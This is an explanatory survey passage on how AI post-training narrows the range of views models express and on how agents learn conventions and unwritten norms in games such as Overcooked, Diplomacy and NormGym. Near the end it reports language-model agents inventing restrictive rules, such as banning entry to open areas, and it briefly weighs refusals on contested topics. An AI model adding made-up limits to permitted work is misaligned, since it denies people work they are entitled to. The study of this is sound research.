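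Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues collected feedback with these problems in mind for PRISM, a dataset they released in 2024. About 1,500 people from 75 countries described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model. They then talked with a range of models, sometimes about values or controversial subjects, and scored the replies. The dataset links each score to the person who gave it, so researchers can study individuals as well as averages. Ghafouri and colleagues used these links to tell that the three scores for "Hello" came from the same person.

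Many datasets don't show how raters disagreed. HelpSteer2 at first included only the average of its raters' scores and later added the individual ones, which Xu and colleagues want other datasets to include too. With only the average, nobody can tell a reply that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half hate.

Developers can also ask the public for principles instead of ratings. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic used the rules that had broad support as a constitution for training a model. This gives people a say in the standards, which they don't have when they only compare replies.

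Looking for broad support tends to leave out the issues that divide people. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that methods based on consensus may underrepresent marginalised groups. General principles also leave many specific cases undecided. Nearly everyone can agree that a chatbot should be kind and honest, and still disagree about whether it should tell someone that her sister is overreacting. An AI judge then decides such cases each time it applies the principles.

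### When a view should lose

Preserving every disagreement would be a mistake. If a fifth of raters believe that antibiotics cure colds, a model that matched those proportions would give one user in five that false advice. Max-min training could do worse, because a small group that enjoys cruel replies might count as the worst-off group, and training would then make the model crueller to satisfy them.

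Halpern and colleagues partly address this by removing reward models that disagree unusually often with the raters as a whole. They prove that removing them need not make the remaining set much less accurate. But the test measures only how unusual a view is. A rater who spots a dangerous dose that everyone else missed also disagrees with the majority, as did many people whose moral views later became widely accepted.

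A developer therefore needs another reason to overrule people, such as evidence that a belief is false or that acting on it would hurt someone. Finding one is straightforward for antibiotics but much harder for the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries, where each side had a defensible professional view. On highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than trying to mirror the population. They add that neutral answers can contain hidden bias and that frequent refusals make a model less useful.

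Some situations allow only one decision. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue a single binding ruling but also publish the dissenting judges' reasons. A chatbot could do something similar by recommending a phone call and adding that many people would rather receive a letter, so the user can decide which her sister would prefer.

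## How much post-training narrows what models say

In theory, if 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer, training with a small λ can make a model give that answer almost every time. Researchers can check how much a real model narrows by asking it the same question many times and comparing its answers. If they repeat this with copies of the model saved during training, they can also see which stage removed the variety.

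Early results suggested that RLHF was responsible for the narrowing. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that it made a model's answers less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. That year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used survey questions to study whose opinions language models reflect, and provided some of the early evidence that released models don't readily adopt a particular opinion when told to. Newer studies attribute more of the narrowing to supervised fine-tuning, and some of it to pretraining.

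### Measuring how far answers differ

Semantic diversity is how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Suppose a model answers the message about the missed engagement party 16 times. Counting the different words it uses would be a poor measure of semantic diversity, because "write to her" and "send your sister a letter" give the same advice but have almost no words in common.

To measure it, researchers use a separate model, called an embedding model, that turns each answer into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Semantic diversity is then

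```
D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers
```

where eᵢ is the list for answer i. Say that two answers recommend a letter and have a similarity of 0.9, while a third recommends a phone call and has similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 with the others. The average is 0.6, so D is 0.4. If the third answer also recommended a letter, D might be only 0.1.

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. For 16 answers, it runs from 1, when they are identical, to 16, when they have nothing in common.

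### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how each stage affects diversity. It compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released copies from every stage of post-training. Each version had 7 billion parameters and answered every prompt 16 times. The 15 tasks included maths, programming, summaries, stories and PRISM's questions about values. Some versions write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers measured only the final answers.

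One of the 13 was the base model, meaning the model after pretraining. The others belonged to three lines:

- *Think* learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training with DPO followed, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- *Instruct* went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million supervised examples came from a broader mix of sources and left out the reasoning.
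- *RL-Zero* consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did.

The table shows the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
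| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Training a model to copy two teachers removed more variety than any other stage and left little for preference training to remove. The Instruct line still had some variety to lose, and on one set of news summaries DPO cut its diversity from 0.28 to 0.08. The two lines ended with similar diversity. Across all tasks, the effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, and on GSM8K maths problems it fell to 1.3.

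The loss of semantic diversity is easy to miss because the wording became more varied on many tasks. For stories, Karouzos and colleagues' measure of lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, meaning the stories became more alike in content.

On the PRISM questions, where people have good reasons to disagree, the Think line lost 78 per cent of its semantic diversity. Broader sources only delayed the loss for Instruct, which had lost 65 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 78 per cent by the end of training. All six models trained only with rewards kept at least 90 per cent of their diversity.

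The table makes the comparison between Think and Instruct look cleaner than it is. Instruct's supervised training started from the Think model that had already copied the two teachers, so its 38 per cent loss is what remained after the model lost 62 per cent of its diversity and then regained about two-fifths of that loss. This shows that broader examples can restore some variety, but not how they would have affected a fresh base model. The two sets of examples also differ in content, not just in the number of sources. After supervised fine-tuning, Instruct was less varied than Think on two of the 15 tasks.

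Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made the models' answers more alike. They stopped the Think models from reasoning and concluded that this did not restore variety, so the narrowing must lie in the models' weights. But on the three summary tasks, the final Think model's diversity roughly doubled when it could not reason, although at least some of its summaries also became much worse.

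### Good variety and bad variety

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. A model that always gets a sum right will give the same answer 16 times, and nobody would want it to be more creative. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured how much of the fall in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers:

| Task | Share of the fall that remained |
|---|---|
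| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was faulty code. This check isn't possible for stories or questions about values, which have no answer key.

An AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. The reward-only models, none of whose rewards concerned story writing, kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories. But their stories won only about half the time, so they were no better than the base model's.

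These models were also not much better at maths than the base model. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. They may have stayed so varied partly because training had changed them so little. But three of the six lost between 44 and 51 per cent of their diversity on Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests.

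Losing variety is a practical drawback even when questions have a right answer. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had less room to improve, but this method also can't correct errors when all 16 attempts are nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, because that answer was often the misconception.

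A fall in semantic diversity doesn't show whose views have disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether two answers contradict each other. A score of 1 is neutral, and higher scores mean more contradiction than agreement. On the PRISM questions, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers had become much more alike by the main measure, but they still showed more contradiction than agreement. The researchers can't tell whether this reflects a range of opinions or an inconsistent model.

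### Taking the other side when told to

A narrow default can be useful if users can override it. An assistant may suggest a recipe with meat, as long as it switches when the user says she is vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) use this example in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* to distinguish two kinds of narrowing. Default collapse means a model nearly always expresses one perspective when nobody has asked for a particular one. Steerability loss means it also becomes worse at taking up another perspective when told to.

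To test for both, they trained models towards one side of a disagreement and watched what happened to the other side. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it flexible. The questions cover six pairs of values, including individualism and collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each pair, for 12 runs per model. They held back some questions for testing, including all those about work or family.

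For each saved copy of a model, they measured how often it chose the trained side by default. They then told it to answer according to one value, and in a separate prompt according to the opposite value, and counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. Finally, they tested recognition by asking it which answer expressed each value, and again it had to be right both times. The results for Llama 3.1, after three passes of supervised fine-tuning, were:

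| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognises both answers | 76% | 11% |

The change spread to work and family, subjects absent from the training questions, on which the models chose the trained side 99 per cent of the time. Gemma 4, GPT-4.1 mini and models trained with DPO or RLHF followed the same pattern. With RLHF, Llama chose the trained side by default 52 per cent of the time at λ = 0.2, 69 per cent at λ = 0.05 and 90 per cent at λ = 0.02.

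A model might fail to take the other side because it refuses to, or because it can't recognise which answer the instruction calls for. In most cases where steering failed, recognition also failed. Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama models only to recognise which answer went with which value. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from almost zero to more than 90 per cent, and the models largely kept their trained default. A developer may therefore be able to give a model a firm default and still let users override it.

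Whether the models had forgotten what the opposing values meant is less certain. Before training, Llama followed both instructions on 88 per cent of questions but recognised both answers on only 76 per cent, so a model can pass the steering test on a question without passing the recognition test. A model that guessed would recognise both answers about 25 per cent of the time, so the trained model's score of 11 per cent suggests that it was often picking its favoured answer whatever the question. This could be a habit specific to questions with two options.

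The results without answer options support this reading. An AI judge rated the models' free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 fully took the side in question. By default, Llama's score for the trained side rose from 4.0 to 6.1. When Llama was told to argue for the opposite side, its score for that side fell from 6.3 to 5.1, so it still mostly followed the instruction but argued less strongly than before. With RLHF, stronger training shifted the free-text default further, but steerability in these answers did not follow the same pattern.

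Dierking and colleagues don't claim to have shown that losing recognition causes models to lose steerability. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may have helped directly with the other. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, and they trained the models only on one-sided answers to one kind of question, whereas real post-training has many aims.

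### Choosing the mix of views in advance

Less training pressure would preserve more views, but it would also give up some of what post-training is for. Dierking and colleagues propose keeping the pressure and adding a target for how often each perspective should appear. Training then maximises

```
E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) − μ · KL( p ‖ q )
```

The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective. In the third, p is the share of the policy's replies that express each perspective, q is the share that the developer wants, and μ is the price of missing the target. (They write the two prices as 1/β and 1/η.) For any perspective s, the best share is

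```
p*(s)  ∝  p₁(s)^(1−w) · q(s)^w,    w = μ / (λ + μ)
```

where p₁(s) is the share that ordinary RLHF would produce. The larger μ is compared with λ, the closer the result is to the target. The new term changes only how often each perspective appears. Among the replies that recommend a phone call, the proportions stay exactly as ordinary RLHF would have them, so the model still favours the best-written ones.

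When raters prefer a written apology to a phone call by 60 to 40, ordinary RLHF with λ = 0.1 would recommend the letter 98 per cent of the time. If the developer sets a target of 60/40, the letter's share falls to 90 per cent with μ = 0.1 and to 68 per cent with μ = 0.9. As λ shrinks towards zero, ordinary RLHF recommends the letter every time, but with μ = 0.9 the letter's share levels off at 70 per cent. Views included in the target therefore never disappear completely, though with μ = 0.1 the phone call would appear in only about one reply in a hundred.

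They developed stance-distribution matching to do this. One AI judge identifies the prompts that raise the disagreement. The model answers each of those prompts several times, and a second judge places every answer on a scale between the two sides. Training then penalises the model if the overall mix of answers across all these prompts differs from the target mix.

Pooling the answers requires much less sampling, and Dierking and colleagues argue that it is also the more natural goal, since most users ask once and the mix across all users is what matters. But a model could achieve the right overall mix by always recommending letters to people who have quarrelled with a sister and phone calls to people who have quarrelled with a brother, in which case each user would still get only one view.

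They have tested the method in two settings and call the evaluation preliminary. In both, the model learned to favour one side of a rewarded value, while its answers on a different value moved closer to the target mix. They haven't tested whether the method preserves steerability. The developer chooses the target, as with the groups or weights in the methods for combining raters' preferences. This helps when a popular belief is false, because the target doesn't have to match what raters think.

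### Sameness in the base model

Describing this narrowing as a "loss" assumes that the base model gave varied answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that base models already tend towards a few answers, and that post-training mostly reveals and strengthens this tendency. They began with 100 open-ended questions known to draw similar answers. In two families of open models, the answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more similar.

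To look for the source, they then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a …". None of the 30 concerned the five topics they planned to test. Afterwards, the model favoured one image for most of those topics, such as a river for time. Since the examples contained no rivers, that preference must have come from pretraining.

Next, they added one metaphor for each test topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the image the model already used most often, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of its answers. When it used the image that had ranked sixth, that image appeared in only 1 to 12 per cent. After they added the line "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its answers and did not use the sandwich image.

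Prompting alone could narrow the answers in much the same way. Given a bare sentence to complete, the base model compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the sentence, Llama compared time to a river in 87 per cent of completions. The same prefix also narrowed the answers of Olmo 3 and Qwen3, which both settled on a thief.

This helps to explain why supervised fine-tuning narrows models so quickly. A base model can continue a text as a poet, a bored teenager or a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning on any set of an assistant's answers trains it to respond as the assistant. But this can't fully explain the narrowing in Olmo 3, where retraining on examples from more sources restored some of the variety. Fortier and colleagues did not vary the overall mix of their fine-tuning data. They studied five topics and fine-tuned one base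 model, which picked up even the sandwich once they had repeated it five to seven times. A developer's data may well repeat a point of view far more often than that.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, makes a similar claim about style, based on how often models use features such as headings, bullet points and the phrase "delve into". Across four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the difference was not statistically significant. Four pairs are weak evidence that there is no difference, especially since overuse of these features rose in three of them.

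### When two answers count as the same

Most of these findings rely on embeddings, and Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) question how well those measure similarity in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, and no significant correlation with their ratings of similarity in form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence did better on meaning, with a correlation of 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, although people rated its overall similarity only 2 out of 5.

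One problem is that two answers to the same question share a topic, and embeddings are good at detecting topics. An apologetic letter and an angry one are both about the sister and the party, so an embedding model may place them closer together than a reader would.

Whether models appear to be growing more alike can depend on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures of content and form. Different developers' models had moved 10 per cent closer to one another when measured by embeddings, but almost 10 per cent further apart when measured by sentence matching. Fourteen of the 21 measures that changed significantly between models showed them growing less alike.

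The trend was clearer within individual models, whose repeated answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. On most measures, different models did not become more like one another. Someone who asks several assistants may therefore still get a range of answers, while someone who relies on one will get much the same answer every time.

This criticism weakens the Olmo 3 results less than it weakens claims that all models are converging. Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of one model on identical prompts, so the shared topic affected every version in the same way. The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on the measure used. On PRISM, semantic diversity fell by 78 per cent, but how much the answers contradicted one another changed only slightly, and a measure based on sentence matching might have given a different figure again.

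### Copying, scoring and the missing raters

The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its examples, so it doesn't favour a majority the way maximising a reward does. A model trained on advice from a hundred people, forty of whom recommended a phone call, should recommend a call about 40 per cent of the time. A model trained on the outputs of two teacher models can learn only the variety in those outputs, which is why Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to collect examples from several models with different training. In Dierking and colleagues' supervised runs, every example took the same side, and the trained models took that side every time.

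A reward affects only the qualities it measures. A program that checks sums, for example, does not reward one kind of apology over another, and the reward-only Olmo 3 models kept most of their variety on questions of value. Training a model to copy a few sources can therefore narrow it more than training it on a scalar reward. But the models in this comparison learned little from their rewards. Training on preferences reduced the Instruct line's variety by another 23 points, and RLHF made Llama almost completely one-sided when λ was small enough.

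None of these studies varied the number or diversity of human raters while keeping everything else the same. Instruct's preference data included pairs that a GPT model had judged. Dierking and colleagues simulated disagreement in some RLHF runs by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25 or 45 per cent of the training questions. Random reversals resemble careless raters more than a minority with a consistent point of view.

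For a direct test, developers would train several copies of one model on the same requests and replies, with the same λ, and change only who rated the replies. They would then measure the default and the steerability of each copy.

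## Learning unwritten norms and conventions

Even the most varied group of raters judges only the model's own replies, but much of what people teach a newcomer depends on how everyone else behaves. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left, and it works because others follow it. A norm is a shared rule about what is acceptable, which people maintain by reacting to those who break it. People seldom write down conventions or norms, and a reward for completing a task may contain no information about them. Most experiments on the subject use simple games, where researchers can control what the learner sees.

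### Which side of the road

Suppose a driver gets 1 point for passing an oncoming car safely and 0 for a collision:

```
                   others drive left    others drive right
I drive left               1                     0
I drive right              0                     1
```

Developers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. In this game, the copies score 1 every time if they all drive on the same side, and chance events early in training decide which side they settle on. If the agent then joins a population that drives on the right, there is an even chance that it learned to drive on the left, so its expected score is 0.5.

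More self-play can't teach the agent which side a particular country uses, because swapping left and right throughout the game leaves every score the same. To learn this, the agent needs one bit of information about what other people do.

An agent can learn which side of the road to drive on by watching other drivers. If it knows that they all share one convention and keep to it 95 per cent of the time, and it initially considers both sides equally likely, then seeing one car on the right makes it 95 per cent sure of the convention. A second car on the right makes it 99.7 per cent sure. The agent could also learn from reward by driving among these people, but it might crash before it learns. A single number can therefore convey the convention if it comes from the right population, so the problem here is where the feedback comes from rather than what form it takes.

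Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, built a version of this problem. Ten agents moved around a grid, gaining 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent moved to a group with the opposite convention scored worse. The researchers then gave new agents a few recorded actions from the group they would join, and trained them to maximise

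```
expected reward + w · Σ log π( a | s )
```

where the sum covers each recorded action a in situation s, and w is the weight given to imitation. Twenty recorded actions, two from each driver, were enough to get the agents onto the correct side. Agents that only imitated the 20 actions, without any reward, drove badly. The reward taught them how to drive, and the recordings taught them where.

Another of their games required a simple language. A speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send a listener one of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 equally good ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so identifying the one a partner uses takes nearly 13 bits of information. A speaker and a listener trained in different pairs could not communicate. Again, a fairly small number of observations combined with self-play solved the problem.

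Observation also helped where one convention was better than the other. In one game, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point, or catch a stag worth 5 points to each if they reached it together. An agent gains nothing by hunting alone, and agents trained only by self-play never learned to hunt. Agents that were also given examples of hunting often did. In all three games, though, the existing population consisted of programs with a settled convention, and human groups are less consistent.

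### Cooking with a stranger

Self-play has produced programs that beat people at Go and other competitive games. In those games, a program that has planned for perfect play can only benefit from an opponent's mistake, but in a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can ruin the plan for both players.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this human model as its partner. For comparison, they trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of agents that practised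 together.

Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The overall difference between agents was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), but smaller than with simulated partners.

One kitchen was a ring, which recreated the driving problem. For any given part of the task, agents trained without the human model usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no such preference, so the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way. When carrying onions, the agent trained with the human model tended to follow the person's choice of route. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the differences were smaller with real people because people can learn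 how an agent behaves and work around it.

The human model behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so they also considered whether the agent had benefited simply from variety, rather than from training with a partner that resembled people. They thought this unlikely, because agents trained in a population had much the same trouble as those trained by self-play. But they accepted that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

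### Varied partners instead of human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) showed that varied training partners could help more than Carroll and colleagues expected. They trained several agents separately by self-play, saved copies of each at different stages, and then trained a new agent to work with all the copies. The fully trained partners could have different conventions because they had never practised together, while the early copies were clumsy, like beginners. In a similar cooking game, the new agent scored significantly higher with people than agents trained by self-play, in an ordinary population, or with a model of human play. People also strongly preferred it as a partner.

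The comparison depends on how good the human model is, so it doesn't mean that human data is useless. Carroll and colleagues said that theirs was very poor in two of the five kitchens. A model based on more games might have been harder to beat.

The result makes sense if people follow a variety of conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) included a user study that examined moments in the ring-shaped kitchen when the right move depended on the convention. The convention found by self-play was the best match in only half of these cases. An agent trained to handle several conventions scored higher with people than an expert human partner did on average (p = 0.045).

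Varied partners can still all lack something that matters to people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. However many partners developers train to maximise the score, all of them make onion soup, because the task reward gives them no reason to make tomato soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with these partners by Strouse and colleagues' method spoils it.

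Another option is to vary the kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent able to work in any kitchen might need to learn more general ways of coordinating, which might be closer to what people do. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found some support for this. But in the paper's own test, where two agents had to meet at either of two equally good locations, agents trained by self-play in many layouts still formed private conventions. With unfamiliar partners and locations, they earned only about half as much reward as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

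Zhang and colleagues also trained their agent to predict what would happen next, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner. They then had 73 people play Overcooked with six types of agent in two kitchens. Their agent scored highest, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained in both. People also rated it the most adaptable.

Training with varied partners can therefore replace some human data, because it teaches an agent to watch its partner and adapt. An agent trained with both left-driving and right-driving partners would learn to look for other cars before choosing a side. But on an empty road it would have to guess, because its training contains no information about which country it is in.

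### Staying close to human play

Diplomacy is a harder test because a player has to adapt to several others at once. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres and move simultaneously, so an attack often depends on another player's support. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and have to infer one another's plans from their moves.

According to Bakhtin and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), an earlier program called DORA, trained without human games, was better than people at a two-player version. In the full game, it played poorly with anyone but copies of itself. The remedy they pursued combines self-play with a penalty for moving away from a model that imitates human players. This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with human play in place of the starting model:

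```
E[ game score ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π_human )
```

If two moves have equal scores, exp(score/λ) is the same for both, and the solution keeps them in the proportions that people use. The penalty therefore preserves human conventions between equally good moves, even when λ is small. If one move is clearly stronger, the solution can favour it over the move people usually play. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program with a related penalty played much better than one based on pure imitation and predicted human moves at least as well.

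The KL penalty in language model training may have a similar benefit. The starting model learned conventions, such as how to open a letter or signal a joke, from text written by people. A reward that doesn't depend on these conventions doesn't push the model to change them, and the penalty discourages accidental drift away from them.

### When breaking the rule pays

A driver who ignores the convention usually suffers for it, but someone who jumps a queue gets served sooner, so a reward for being served favours jumping the queue. People discourage queue-jumping with sanctions such as a glare or a sharp word.

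*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents can learn such rules from a community's reactions. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, where several other agents are going about their business. It has to reach a target, such as a seat or a counter, and then leave. Nothing physically prevents agents from breaking the place's hidden norm, but whenever one does, a red cross appears on it for everyone to see.

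The researchers wrote 50 arbitrary norms so that the models couldn't rely on familiar etiquette. One allows movement only on even-numbered turns, another requires a zigzag queue, and a third assigns exits by shirt colour. The newcomer had 200 steps to explore while keeping a written hypothesis about the norm. It then took that hypothesis into new episodes, where the shortest route to its goals always broke the norm.

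| Newcomer | Goals reached | Both goals reached with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| Best smaller open model | 49.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Best person on each norm tested | 100% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm once it knew it, so most of its failures came from not working out what the norm was. The leading models did only slightly worse in new places with the same norms. The human figure uses the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but not how well they do on average.

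Li and colleagues also trained simpler agents from scratch on reward alone, with a separate agent for each norm and a million steps of training. Each goal earned 10 points and each violation lost 20. The better of two designs reached both goals without a violation in only 12.7 per cent of tests. It stood still on more than half its steps, which helped it avoid penalties. When trained without penalties for violations and collisions, it reached 98.3 per cent of its goals, but it reached both without a violation in only 8.7 per cent of tests. The experiment used one basic algorithm, trained once per norm, so it doesn't show that every reward would fail.

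Numerical feedback can teach a prohibition under easier conditions. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a goal on a small grid while avoiding prohibited areas. It learned well both from a teacher's scores of how appropriate each step was and from a mix of these scores and instructions about what to do. But the teachers were simulated and gave feedback on every step. The agent also knew in advance that the rule concerned the colours of the squares, and had only five colours to evaluate, whereas a newcomer to a real community first has to work out which features matter.

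### What reactions to other people reveal

A learner that relies on rewards for its own acts gets information only about acts it has tried, so it usually has to break a ban to discover it. By watching other people, it can learn about many more acts without being penalized, including acts it would never have thought of.

Even the absence of a reaction is informative. Suppose a newcomer to the café knows that the norm is one of six: everyone must use the left door, the bottom door or the right door, or else one of these three doors is forbidden. Someone leaves by the left door and nobody reacts. If violations always draw a reaction, only three norms are still possible:

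- everyone must use the left door
- the bottom door is forbidden
- the right door is forbidden

Then someone leaves by the bottom door and again nobody reacts, which rules out the first two. The newcomer now knows that the right-hand door is forbidden, although nobody has broken the rule.

The learner could get the same information from its own exits, but it would risk breaking the rule. After one safe exit by the left door, trying the bottom door would break the rule under two of the three remaining norms. A learner that only avoids penalties would keep using the left door and never learn about the other doors.

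The language models made poor use of this kind of evidence. An AI judge rated how close their written beliefs were to the true norm. The beliefs improved most after the model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. The introduction to *NormGym* makes the stronger claim that models fail to learn from others at all. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own violations.

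In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not come within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this imaginary rule 173 times without being sanctioned. The model revised this conclusion only after it was sanctioned itself.

The test's design may explain some of this. The prompt stated in words when the model had been sanctioned, and the model's memory of each step included this too. According to the paper's description of the prompts, sanctions on others appeared as marks in the picture, which are easier to overlook. The model's memory also covered only the last ten steps in detail, but this can't be the full explanation, because at about three such moves per step, ten steps would still contain around 30 counterexamples.

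Models also invented rules. In Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43 per cent of the rules had no basis in the true norm, and many of these prohibited entry to areas that were open. This caution may do little harm in a café, but an assistant in a hospital could waste a lot of time avoiding corridors that everyone else uses.

### Training on other agents' behaviour

Li and colleagues tested whether training could help by using reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model. In the most successful version, the model practised choosing permitted actions for itself and judging whether another agent's move would break the norm, and a program checked its answers. On norms absent from training, accuracy at these tasks rose from 39.7 to 70.2 per cent. In the full game, success without a violation rose from 0 to only 13.7 per cent (seven of 51 episodes), and the model's beliefs still barely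 changed in response to other agents' behaviour.

A larger model might benefit more. The training also rewarded isolated decisions, so it never directly rewarded the model for watching a community and working out its rule over time. In social meta-learning, rewarding whole conversations made a model better at using a teacher's corrections. A comparable experiment would let the model observe a community for a while and then reward it for behaving acceptably in a new situation.

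Researchers can build machines that learn from sanctions on others. Li and colleagues cite an agent by Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) that acquired norms from public sanctions, and a system by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) that inferred rules from others' behaviour and violations. The second system reasons much like the person in the café, by process of elimination, and this works well when the designer can list the possible norms in advance.

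### Do models already know the norms?

One objection is that pretraining text already contains many human corrections, so a model may have learned most norms before anyone gives it feedback.

*Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) offers some early support for this view. The researchers tested models on 12,383 multiple-choice questions based on an American school curriculum. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 89.4 per cent, close to their reference score of 90 for pupils who had mastered the material. Llama 2's chat version did far better than its base model. The researchers credit RLHF, though some of the difference may reflect better handling of multiple-choice questions.

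But four-fifths of the questions were about language, such as whether a sentence about spinach states a fact or an opinion. Others covered history and government. A pupil could answer all of these correctly without knowing how to behave around other people. The norms the test did cover were ones adults have written down for children, which are the most likely to appear in pretraining text.

NormGym has the opposite bias because its norms are arbitrary by design, which removes most of the help a model could get from pretraining. Real communities usually have local versions of familiar rules. In Li and colleagues' example, a new care home employee has to learn when it is acceptable to change the television channel. A model may already know that residents have favourite programmes and dislike interruptions. This would leave it with a short list of likely rules, and one resident's complaint might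 be enough to identify the right one.

Pretraining therefore provides general knowledge of norms, while local feedback teaches those of a particular community, and a model with good general knowledge should need less feedback. But general knowledge can mislead if a community differs from those most common in the training text. A model that has learned one country's manners may misread silence in another as approval. The NormGym results are a reason for caution, since the strongest models still missed many norms after 200 steps of observation.

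### When norms change

On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The next morning, a learner that gave equal weight to every recorded journey would still have chosen the left, despite having decades of excellent data. A visitor would have learned the new rule by watching the traffic.

A language model's weights stay fixed between training runs, while people's views of acceptable behaviour keep changing. Hillier and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warned that language models can keep reproducing the same views as social attitudes shift. Retraining on newer text helps only once people have written enough about the change, and even then there may be far more old text than new.

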